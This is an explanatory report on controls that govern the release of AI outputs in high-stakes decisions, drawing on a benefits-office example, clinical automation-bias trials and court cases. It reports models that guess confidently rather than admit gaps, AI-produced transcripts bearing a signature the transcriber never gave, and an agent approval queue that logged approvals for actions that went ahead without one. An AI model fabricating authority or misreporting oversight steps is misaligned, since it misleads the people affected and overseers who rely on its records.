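# Output release controls for AI systems: advisory-only outputs, review before release, restricted visibility and structured formats

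## What are output release controls, and what risk do they reduce?

An output release control is a rule or mechanism that governs which people or software, if any, may use an AI output once a model has produced it, and in what form. Organisations need these controls most for high-stakes decisions, meaning those that materially affect someone's health, liberty, legal rights, money, work, housing or access to services. An organisation can treat an output as advice only, hold it until a qualified person approves it, limit who sees it and when, or require it to follow a format that people and software can check.

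These controls are one part of what researchers call human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, where a person halts, changes or overrides a single output before it does harm, from the slower work of watching a system across many cases and retraining it. Release controls are a form of real-time oversight.

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) is the largest food-assistance programme in the United States. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) lists its eligibility criteria as income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to read each SNAP application and its supporting documents, then draft a recommendation to approve or deny. One applicant submits a pay stub that covers two weeks. The model treats it as one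 week's pay, calculates double her actual income, and drafts a denial. The draft reads well and cites the correct income limit.

### From a wrong draft to a wrong decision

The model's draft doesn't affect the applicant until a caseworker sees it, believes it and acts on it. She is harmed only if four things happen: the output is wrong, it reaches a decision, nobody catches the mistake, and someone acts on it, here by sending a denial letter that leaves her without a month of groceries. If any one of these doesn't happen, she gets her benefits.

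The path is easy to overlook because nobody has to plan it. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, give an example from policing in which an AI summary of an incident report looks like a clerical convenience until a supervisor reads it when deciding whether to escalate a safeguarding concern. In the benefits office, a case summary that the model wrote for the filing system could similarly become the only thing a busy caseworker reads at renewal six months later. A *bypass* is any route by which people use an output without it passing through its control.

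Most of the difficulty lies in the believing stage. *Reliance* means acting on an output or letting it settle a judgement, and it becomes *overreliance* when the output is wrong. A model error alone is not overreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the same distinction by excluding AI incidents in which a system erred but no human trust was involved. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and give too little weight to evidence against it. Under the EU's AI Act, human overseers are expected to stay alert to this bias, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes.

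### Where each control acts

An *advisory-only output* may inform a person's decision but cannot itself carry the decision out. In the office, the draft denial has no button that sends it, so the caseworker has to enter her own determination. This prevents the software from denying a claim with nobody involved. Beyond that, it helps only as far as the caseworker actually forms a judgement. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbot was accurate. That finding does not show what happens when the output is wrong, as with the misread pay stub.

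A *review gate* is a point where the office holds an output back from use until an authorised person approves, edits or rejects it. This adds a chance to catch errors before anyone uses the output. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) describes a similar control for state agencies, in which a responsible person confirms, before "distribution or decision", that an output is correct and fit for use, and approves its release. The reviewer's authority is part of the definition. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) distinguishes the operator, who uses the system directly, from the reviewer, who has supervisory authority and validates the outputs. A colleague's informal check of a draft letter is not a review gate if the caseworker could have sent the letter without it.

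*Role-restricted visibility* means showing an output, or parts of it, only to people in certain roles or at a certain point in their work. The office might hide the model's recommendation until the caseworker has worked out the applicant's income herself. It might also keep drafts away from front-desk staff, who could otherwise tell an applicant about a denial that nobody has decided on. Both rules act on the seeing stage. The first also affects belief, because the caseworker has already written down her own figure when she sees the model's.

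A *structured output* has to follow a fixed set of fields and value types, called a schema. Instead of writing three paragraphs about the applicant's finances, the model fills in fields for gross pay, pay period, source document and monthly income. If it enters "weekly" as the pay period but the pay stub covers fourteen days, a reviewer or a simple program can compare the two and find the mismatch. The format doesn't stop errors by itself, but it makes some of them easier to catch.

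A *compliance-ready artifact* extends the structured format into a finished record or form, with the sources, version and sign-off that an auditor or regulator expects. In California's version of SNAP, such an artifact would have to match the Notice of Action that counties must issue to explain the legal basis for each approval, denial, reduction or termination. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* points out that this notice is often the only public trace of how the office applied the rules. Even a complete notice can be based on an incorrect income figure.

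### How release controls differ from content filters

Many AI products already check outputs before anyone sees them, but usually for a different purpose. A content filter looks for material that the system should give to nobody, such as instructions for a weapon. *SAGE* (2026), a design for guardrails around generative AI, is typical in this respect. Its independent checker examines each candidate answer and replaces a disallowed one with a refusal, an explanation and safe alternatives.

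The draft denial would pass any such filter, since it contains nothing forbidden. Its error is a number that is wrong only because it doesn't match one applicant's pay stub. A filter can apply a general policy about kinds of content, but a release control has to deal with permitted content that may be false or unfit for the decision, so somebody usually has to look at the individual case.

"Release" can also refer to a whole system rather than a single output. *SAGE* includes a signed release gate, where security and safety approvers sign off a version of the system before it goes into service. Their approval covers the model and its settings, but doesn't establish that any particular draft shown to a caseworker is right.

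### A worked example with invented numbers

Some arithmetic with invented numbers makes the differences between the controls easier to see. Researchers have measured in experiments how often people follow wrong advice and how many errors reviewers catch, but both rates vary.

Suppose the model drafts 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. If software carried out every draft, the office would make 50 wrong decisions. If the drafts were only advice and caseworkers followed the wrong ones 60% of the time, the office would make 30 wrong decisions.

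Next, the office adds a review gate. Staff bypass it for 10% of outputs, perhaps because urgent cases go straight through, so 5 of the 50 wrong drafts are never reviewed. Reviewers have a *catch rate* (the share of wrong outputs that they stop or correct before release) of 60%, so they catch 27 of the other 45 and miss 18. If the office acts on the 18 missed drafts and the 5 unreviewed ones, it makes 23 wrong decisions. If a better format then raises the catch rate to 80%, reviewers miss only 9, and the total falls to 14.

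In general, with W wrong outputs, a bypass share b and a catch rate c, the number of wrong decisions is

W × [b + (1 − b) × (1 − c)].

Even if reviewers caught every error that reached them (c = 100%), 5 wrong decisions would remain because they bypassed review. At some point, an office gains more from preventing bypasses than from training reviewers. With 10% bypass, the review gate leaves fewer wrong decisions than the advisory set-up's 30 only if reviewers catch more than about 44% of the errors that reach them. If tired reviewers caught only 40%, 32 wrong decisions would remain.

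Restricted visibility is not a separate term in this sum, but it could change two of the inputs. Caseworkers who can't see the draft until they have done their own calculation may follow wrong drafts less than 60% of the time. Limiting how many people can open a draft also leaves fewer ways for it to bypass the gate.

The *released-error rate* is the share of released outputs that are wrong. If reviewers correct the errors they catch and the office then releases all 1,000 recommendations, this rate also falls, from 5% with no control to 2.3% with the first gate and 1.4% with the better format.

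### What the gate costs

The gate also delays applicants whose draft recommendations were already correct. All 950 of them would wait for a signature if there were no bypass, and 855 still wait with the 10% bypass.

Some US states run a similar check called preauthorization review, in which an experienced staff member checks a caseworker's benefit decision before any money goes out. They have a growing reason to do so, because from October 2027 a state whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits must pay part of the benefit bill itself. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) reports a case study in which reviewers who looked only at income spent under five minutes on a case, while broader checks took about seven and a half. At five minutes each, reviewing the 900 drafts that pass through the invented gate would take 75 hours of staff time, about 71 of them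 spent on drafts without errors. That is a little under three hours for each of the 27 errors caught, or about two hours per error at the 80% catch rate.

Relins and Birks would consider five minutes too short for reviewing AI text. They argue that a reviewer can find a mistake in a fluent analysis only if she already knows the right analysis or works it out, and by then she has redone the work the model was supposed to save. This seems right for a long narrative about a family's circumstances but less convincing for an income figure, which she can check against a pay stub. The state reviewers' times come from checks of that narrower sort, on decisions that people had made, and don't measure how many errors the reviewers found.

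Chohlas-Wood simulates preauthorization review on public SNAP records to compare ways of choosing what to check, and has to assume how often reviewers correct errors. In the simulation, a reviewer who searches one category of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there. A reviewer who checks a specific discrepancy flagged by an AI tool takes five minutes and has an 80% chance of correcting a real error. Under these assumptions, choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone costs about seven times as much as combining the score with the flags. The gap remained when the assumptions varied within a plausible range, but nobody has yet measured either correction rate in a working office. The software in this study also checks the human's decision, which is the reverse of the running example.

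Reviewers cannot detect some errors from the file alone. If an applicant has a second job and never mentions it, no document in the file shows the income, and Chohlas-Wood assumes that AI flags miss such cases entirely. A human who reads the same file and makes no further enquiries is little more likely to catch them. Suppose that 9 of the 45 wrong drafts at the invented gate were of this type. File review could then catch at most 80% of the wrong drafts, however good the format.

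Reviewers can also do damage. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight sometimes introduces errors of its own, and with so many correct drafts in the pile it doesn't take much. If reviewers wrongly overturned 1% of the 855 correct drafts in front of them, they would add about 9 wrong decisions to the 23. (Caseworkers who treat the drafts as advice can reject good ones too, so this isn't an argument for taking the gate away.)

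### Why stronger models still produce wrong outputs

Improvements in models may not eliminate the 50 wrong drafts. Models keep getting more accurate, but what they do when they lack the answer has not improved steadily.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, asks models factual questions from fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and questions the model declined to answer. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer in half of the cases where it failed to give the correct one, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

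This rate varies widely among the leading models. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put it at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. In September, on an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) had recorded a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6.2 Astra then guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra.

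A model that knows more can also give more wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, ten points more than Argon, but because it also guessed more readily, its wrong answers rose from about 2 to between 4 and 5 in every 100 questions. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, answers 79% correctly and has a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67, so it gets about 12% wrong. Grading may be part of the cause. Most tests give credit for correct answers but don't penalize wrong ones, and Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that this gives developers a reason to build models that attempt every question.

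These figures are not error rates for a benefits office, because the test consists of hard questions answered from memory, while the office's model can read the applicant's documents. But those documents can be incomplete. For example, a pay stub might show an amount but no dates. If the model leaves the pay period blank, the caseworker can see that it is missing and phone the applicant, but if the model guesses "weekly", the entry looks the same as the correct ones around it.

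## Does marking an output as advice stop people from relying on it?

Suppose the benefits office prints "advisory only" at the top of every draft, including the denial based on the misread pay stub. The caseworker still makes the determination and can depart from the draft. In experiments, though, professionals who are free to reject wrong suggestions often follow them, and a general notice that the advice may be wrong doesn't reliably prevent this.

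### Three meanings of "advisory"

The word "advisory" can refer to a technical limit, a label or the model's own wording. Under a technical limit, the software can't act on its output. The office's model, for example, can draft a denial but can't send a letter or change a payment. A label is a fixed notice that the office or the supplier adds, such as "AI-generated, may contain errors". The model's wording is advisory when it hedges ("the income appears to exceed the limit"), gives information without a verdict, or refers the reader to a professional.

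A technical limit works whatever the caseworker believes. If the model has no access to the payment system, its error can't reach the applicant until a person acts, however confident the draft sounds. But the limit lasts only as long as nobody works around it. If the office later installs a script that copies each recommendation into the determination field, the drafts will carry the same notice as before while the software makes the decisions. Nor does the limit have any effect on a caseworker who copies the wrong income figure herself. (EU law can treat a score as the decision itself when the people who receive it draw on it heavily.)

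Readers may learn from a label that a model wrote a draft, and the label may remind them to check it. But it doesn't help them choose which drafts to check, because it appears on every one. If 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, the 950 correct ones carry the same label.

Hedging could discourage people from relying on wrong drafts if the model hedged more in them, but a draft based on a misread pay stub reads as fluently as any other. Leaving out the recommendation is a stronger measure. If the model lists only the pay-stub entries and the income limit, a caseworker has no recommendation to copy, though she can still copy a wrong entry.

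### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how far professionals follow suggestions they are free to reject. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings, which doctors use to decide what to do next for the patient. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested.

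The suggestions for the first 10 images were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release by RSNA, the radiological society that publishes the journal.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
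|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists made fewer errors when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, gave the wrong category more than half the time. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

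This experiment used no AI. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves and presented them as a system's output, so the result is about how people respond to what they believe is machine advice. Better models would give people fewer wrong suggestions, but people wouldn't necessarily respond differently to the ones that remain.

The figures don't give a rate for ordinary practice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that 12 errors in 40 is far more than radiologists would see from systems in clinical use, and that the readings didn't affect any patient. As Diagnostic Imaging reported, the researchers also didn't measure how well the radiologists read without AI. The gap of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the damage from wrong ones. If those readers would have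 rated 60% of the images correctly on their own (an invented figure), right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy to well below the baseline without AI recommendations.

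Sánchez's review includes two further experiments relevant to labelling. In one, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it to either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced accuracy to a similar extent. This suggests that telling people that advice came from a machine doesn't protect them much by itself. The other followed ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% without AI. They seem to have taken the absence of a flag as reassurance, and a warning attached to the AI's flags wouldn't appear in these cases.

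### Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested the same problem with written advice in the summer of 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians could see the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

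Assessors who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group given the original advice and 73.3% in the group given the altered advice, and the difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physician's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Half of the second group's recommendations were still sound, so the loss on the three altered cases was probably larger than the average difference.

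The model's advice did harm even though participants didn't have to use the model. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial doesn't show that the course was useless because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

A person can also agree with wrong advice without having relied on it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to separate agreement from reliance in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant ran during every consultation, but the physicians could see its suggestions in only some of them.

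When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of the consultations where they could see it and in 38.8% of those where they couldn't. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the suggestion, presumably because some cases mislead both doctors and models. Reliance can account for at most the remaining 17 percentage points, and that difference was not statistically significant.

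The same correction applies to the invented example of the benefits office. If caseworkers would have misread 10 of the 30 wrongly decided files even without a draft, the model caused only 20 of the errors.

### Do warnings change what people do?

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared a disclaimer with two other ways of making people more careful with a language model's answers. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 400 participants solved logic questions from the LSAT (the American law-school admission test) and estimated quantities from images. Some saw a disclaimer that stayed on the screen. For others, the researchers highlighted the words the model was least certain about, or removed the direct answer so they had to infer it from the rest of the text.

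The disclaimer worked best of the three methods, improving *appropriate reliance* on the LSAT questions without significantly increasing the time people took. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice as well as rejecting wrong advice. The other two methods reduced overreliance, but they slowed people down and didn't improve appropriate reliance. People can follow less wrong advice by following less advice of any kind, so lower overreliance alone doesn't mean better judgement. Participants also judged their own performance poorly, and their confidence generally rose more when they had wrongly accepted or rejected advice than when they had been right to do so.

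A disclaimer can help, though the benefit appeared in only one of the two tasks. The participants were also in a single experiment, while a caseworker would see the same notice on every draft for years, and there is little good evidence on the effect of that repetition. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) surveyed 52 people and found no significant effect from moving a disclaimer or making it bolder. Some respondents took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty that made the text more trustworthy. But respondents who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, against 3.40 for the most influential version, so the question can't have been a good measure of that influence.

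Warning users about individual cases looks more promising. Dratsch suggested showing users how confident a system is in each output, and a later randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a similar approach. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had again planted serious errors in three. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light. The researchers averaged the judgements of three language models from different families to produce these ratings.

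The physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure, but there is a simple reason to expect the case-specific part to matter more. If all 1,000 drafts in the benefits office carry a warning, 5% of the drafts with a warning are wrong, the same as in the whole pile. Now suppose that software flags only 100 drafts and 40 of them are wrong. A caseworker who checks the flagged drafts finds an error in two out of every five, while the other 900 drafts contain only 10. (Those 10 may then get even less attention than before, since they have in effect received a green light.)

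Attaching an explanation to each draft wouldn't necessarily stop people from relying on the draft. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and Liao, 2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (Columbia DBMI) reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view.

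### How often models still give medical disclaimers

Medical disclaimers in AI answers became much rarer between 2022 and 2025. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models from different years, three times each. They counted as disclaimers only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The rate fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025, though the 2022 figure is less reliable because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across all years, disclaimers were more common in answers about symptoms and treatment (14.1%) than in answers about emergencies (4.8%) or medication safety (2.5%).

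Sharma and colleagues deliberately left out advice to see a doctor, which models still often give. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers to mental-health questions from 41 models, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. About 85% of the answers recommended consulting a professional, and 11% contained a disclaimer about the model's qualifications. A language model classified the answers. On a sample that people also coded, the model found the recommendation in 85% of answers and people found it in 74%, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

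The two studies used different questions and models, so the 11% average doesn't show that disclaimers have come back since 2025. Rates also varied widely between models. Twenty-one of the 41 gave a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, but Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one in 91%. Newer models don't consistently give more or fewer disclaimers. The later Qwen 3.8 Max almost never gave one, while Grok 4.6 gave one in about 40% of its answers to patients and caregivers.

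GPT-5.6 Sol advised patients and caregivers to see a professional in almost every answer. That may be sensible advice, but because it appears every time, it has the same weakness as a fixed label: it doesn't help readers tell a good answer from a bad one. Flathers and colleagues also found some more specific cautions that a reader can act on. Of 541 answers about generalised anxiety that mentioned one of three benzodiazepines, a class of sedative, 539 included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a note that the drug was not a first choice.

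Models gave less cautious answers to professionals. Flathers and colleagues wrote three versions of each case, as if from a clinician, a caregiver and the patient. The models recommended consulting a professional in 66% of answers to clinicians and 95% of answers to caregivers and patients. They also gave a dose in 80 of 211 mentions of two antipsychotics for obsessive-compulsive disorder when answering clinicians, compared with 4 of 82 when answering caregivers and patients.

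This makes sense if the reader is a clinician, who doesn't need advice to consult one. But the clinician versions were also written in terse medical shorthand and the patient versions in casual, misspelled English, so the writing style may have caused some of the difference. Either way, an office can't assume that a chatbot's cautious wording to the public will also appear when its own staff enter a case in professional language. The physicians in the Pakistani trial and the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment followed wrong advice even though they were professionals.

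### Terms of service

AI companies also write the advisory status of outputs into their contracts with users. OpenAI's terms from 29 October 2025 forbid using its services to give individual legal, medical or other licensed advice unless a qualified professional is suitably involved. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reports that some lawyers mistook this for a ban on legal advice. OpenAI said it hadn't changed how its models behave, and ChatGPT continued to draft contracts when asked.

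Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Government described the clause as a way to move responsibility to users. A malpractice claim generally requires some agreement to provide advice, and the terms help OpenAI argue that it never made one. OpenAI might also be able to sue a user for breaking the terms. Oliver Roberts, one of the lawyers, said it was still uncertain whether any of this would work in court. He expected people who represent themselves in court to lose the most, because they would continue to use ChatGPT for legal advice but would find it harder to claim against the company if the advice was wrong.

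The criticism that the clause shifts liability without changing behaviour seems fair when applied to the software. The clause still describes a sensible practice, since a benefits office that followed it would involve a qualified person in each case. But it doesn't show that anyone was involved, and the person who reads the draft denial has probably never seen the terms.

### The case for advice

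Experiments with planted errors show how people respond to wrong advice, but most advice from a good system is right. Sánchez's review includes large trials in which AI advice improved decisions while a clinician made the final decision. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with almost 106,000 participants, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when software marked suspicious spots, compared with 40.4% without it.

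The assistant that Cusacovich and colleagues tested also helped physicians overall, despite its wrong suggestions. Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The comparison somewhat favors the assistant, because the unassisted physicians couldn't look anything up and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes it.

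The effect of advice also depends on who receives it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 28 physicians five cases of rare blood disease each. The physicians diagnosed each case before seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, after seeing them, and again after reading the model's reasoning. The less experienced physicians improved significantly, but the specialists didn't. When the correct disease wasn't on the list, performance often stayed the same or got worse. The study had no comparison group that made second and third attempts without the model's help, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking longer.

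Advice doesn't always help, even when the adviser performs better than the person receiving it. In a trial of 50 physicians that Sánchez reviews, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that screening software works well as advice because a doctor can quickly inspect the spot it marks, while checking a whole diagnosis requires much the same reasoning as making one. The trial didn't test this explanation, but the explanation is consistent with Relins and Birks' argument that a reviewer can judge a fluent analysis only by working out the answer herself.

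The freedom to disagree is valuable when the person has information that the model lacks. The caseworker may have the pay stub open beside the draft, or may have just heard from the applicant that her overtime has ended. That freedom is harmful when the caseworker is less well informed than the model. Medical Economics reports research in which adding a human checker to an AI that already outperformed people made the results significantly worse. It also describes a well-documented tendency, strongest among highly trained experts, to override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate.

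In the benefits office, rejecting correct drafts could cancel almost all of the gain from making the drafts advisory. If the caseworkers who cut the wrong decisions from 50 to 30 also rejected 2% of the 950 correct drafts, they would add 19 new errors, for a total of 49.

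## How does holding an output until someone approves it work?

With a review gate, the software that prints the benefits office's letters won't accept a draft denial until a supervisor has approved it. When drafts are only advice, a caseworker who thinks the denial is correct can send the letter a minute later.

### From draft to release

An output at the gate is always in one of six states, and the gate is a set of rules for how the output can move between them.

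| State | What it means in the benefits office | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The model has written a denial, and nobody has submitted it for review | Pending |
| Pending | The system has locked the denial as version 1, and a supervisor has yet to decide | Approved, edited or rejected |
| Edited | Someone has changed the text or a figure, which creates version 2 | Pending |
| Approved | A supervisor has approved one numbered version | Released, edited, or pending again if the approval expires |
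| Rejected | A supervisor has refused this version, and nobody can send it | None |
| Released | The office has posted the letter | None |

An output can reach the "released" state only from the "approved" state. If the office later finds a mistake in a posted letter, it has to send a correction, which is a new output with its own review.

Suppose the supervisor notices that the pay stub covers two weeks and corrects the applicant's income. Her approval has to apply to the corrected letter, version 2. She can edit and approve in one step if she is authorised to do both. But if a caseworker changes the letter after she has approved it, the approval lapses and the new version goes back to pending. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) calls for renewed review only when an edit changes what the reviewer authorised, so fixing a typo would not require another review. But someone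 then has to decide which edits matter, and in a benefits letter a single digit can matter. For documents this short, sending every edit back for review is probably simpler.

If no supervisor decides by the deadline, the letter stays locked. That protects the applicant from an unreviewed denial but leaves her waiting for a decision, possibly without groceries. The system should therefore pass the case to another supervisor, or to a caseworker who decides from the documents without using the draft.

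Approvals can also go out of date. If the applicant sends in a second pay stub the day after the supervisor signs, the approved letter is based on an incomplete file. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) deals with this by giving each decision a version number and a list of conditions that must still hold when the software acts. The office's list might include "no new documents since approval".

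### The wrong draft in JMOR Properties

*JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026) shows what can happen when someone corrects a draft but nothing ties the correction to the document that goes out. Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal received a petition to review an order that set aside a default, the formal entry that a party has failed to respond in time. It has been settled since at least 1979 that the court has no jurisdiction to review such orders, but the petition claimed that the court had repeatedly granted such reviews. It cited a nonexistent decision attributed to the same court, and real cases that didn't support the claim.

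The court dismissed the petition on 30 June 2026 and ordered the lawyer to explain why it shouldn't sanction him. He replied that he normally has AI software do the research and write a first draft, then verifies every citation and revises the text. He said he had done so here and removed all the false citations, but had worked from the wrong version while making final edits and filed the AI's initial draft. He promised to confirm in future that he was submitting the correct version.

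The court held that filing the wrong draft didn't excuse his failure to verify the citations in the document he filed, and on 12 August it referred him to the Florida Bar for possible discipline. It did not decide whether his account was true. The rules it applied included the state's rule on court filings, to which the Florida Supreme Court (2026) had added an express sanctions provision, effective from 15 June. *Sounding Right, Being Wrong*, an article by the law firm RumbergerKirk, quotes the Supreme Court's warning that AI tools can produce plausible but fabricated authorities.

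If the lawyer's account is accurate, he checked and corrected the petition, but nothing made the filing depend on those checks, so the unchecked version could go out just as easily. Hopkins, who works in the British public sector, makes this the main lesson of the case in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*. Hopkins argues that "human review" can refer to several separate safeguards, one of which is making sure that what the organisation eventually uses is what was approved.

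The lawyer's remedy was to look again before filing, which relies on the same person noticing the same kind of slip. Software could check more reliably. When he approves a version, the software could compute a *hash*, a short code that in practice changes if even one character of the file changes. The filing step would then reject any file with a different hash.

That would have kept the invented cases out of court, but it wouldn't have saved the petition. The lawyer gave the court the revised version he said he had meant to file, and the court found that it, too, left out the established law against his argument. A gate with perfect version control would have released that document exactly as he approved it. Such a gate can guarantee that a reviewer approved what went out, but not that the reviewer noticed what was wrong with it.

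### What a working gate needs

An approval gate works only if it meets all five of these conditions: there is no way to use the output without approval, each approval applies to one exact version, the reviewer has the authority to refuse, a missing answer counts as a refusal, and the system records who approved what.

Other routes around the gate are easy to overlook because the gate appears to work. Jarmak built an approval queue to hold decisions that an AI agent wasn't allowed to make. An audit found that some scripts carried on when a required component was missing, so the system could report an approval step even when an action went ahead without one. The benefits office could make a similar mistake by putting its gate on the "send" button when a nightly mailing run also collects letters from a shared folder. It would do better to put the gate at the last step every letter passes through,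 such as printing. Even then, a caseworker could retype the wrong income figure into a letter of her own.

*Guarded Commits* (2026) describes a way to tie approval to a version. The system stores each approval as a structured record in a ledger that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Immediately before an action, a small program compares the record with the proposed action and blocks the action unless the two match. An investigator can use an ordinary log to find out afterwards that somebody approved something, but the software doesn't check the log before acting.

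A reviewer's authority has to be real as well as formal. Jarmak uses four conditions from a framework by Sterz and colleagues (2024): the person can stop or change the action, can see the evidence, is free to exercise judgement, and intends to do the job. A trainee who can comment on a denial but can't reject it doesn't meet the first condition. A supervisor who sees the letter but not the pay stub can't see all the evidence, and one whose screen approves everything at the end of the shift isn't exercising judgement. Nobody has tested the framework, but its first condition is true almost by definition, since a person who can't stop a letter doesn't control it. Jarmak warns that naming such a person as the reviewer shifts the blame to whoever had the least control.

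The gate has to refuse by default when software breaks, as well as when people don't answer. Engineers say that a gate *fails closed* if it blocks everything when part of it stops working, and *fails open* if it lets everything through. Another of Jarmak's controls, meant to stop changes to code until someone had reproduced the fault, failed open when a required program was missing. If the benefits office's gate fails closed, a broken review system will stop the office from sending any letters, including approvals. The office may need an emergency procedure, but it should require a named person to authorise each letter and leave the same record as the gate. Otherwise staff will be tempted to use it to bypass review on busy days.

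The approval record should come from the gate, not from the document itself. Hopkins describes another case, *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated court transcripts carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature, although she had neither transcribed nor certified them. The opposing lawyers discovered this by obtaining an independent transcript, which differed in 39 places, and by contacting her. A signature block on a denial letter is also weak evidence of approval, because a model can write one. A useful record identifies the reviewer from her login and stores the version of the output, the time, the decision and the documents she was shown.

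### When the output is an action

An *agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks, so its output may be an action, such as sending an email or making a payment, instead of text for someone to read. Under FINOS's *Human-in-the-loop output review*, part of a set of controls for financial firms, users review, approve or modify an agent's outputs before they are "executed or shared". Suppose the benefits office lets an agent email employers about missing pay records, post letters and start payments. The states stay the same, but "released" now means that the agent has acted.

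*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how 15 agent systems request approval. Most request it for one command or call at a time. The simplest offer only "allow" and "deny", while others let the person attach comments or change the proposal, which corresponds to the "edited" state.

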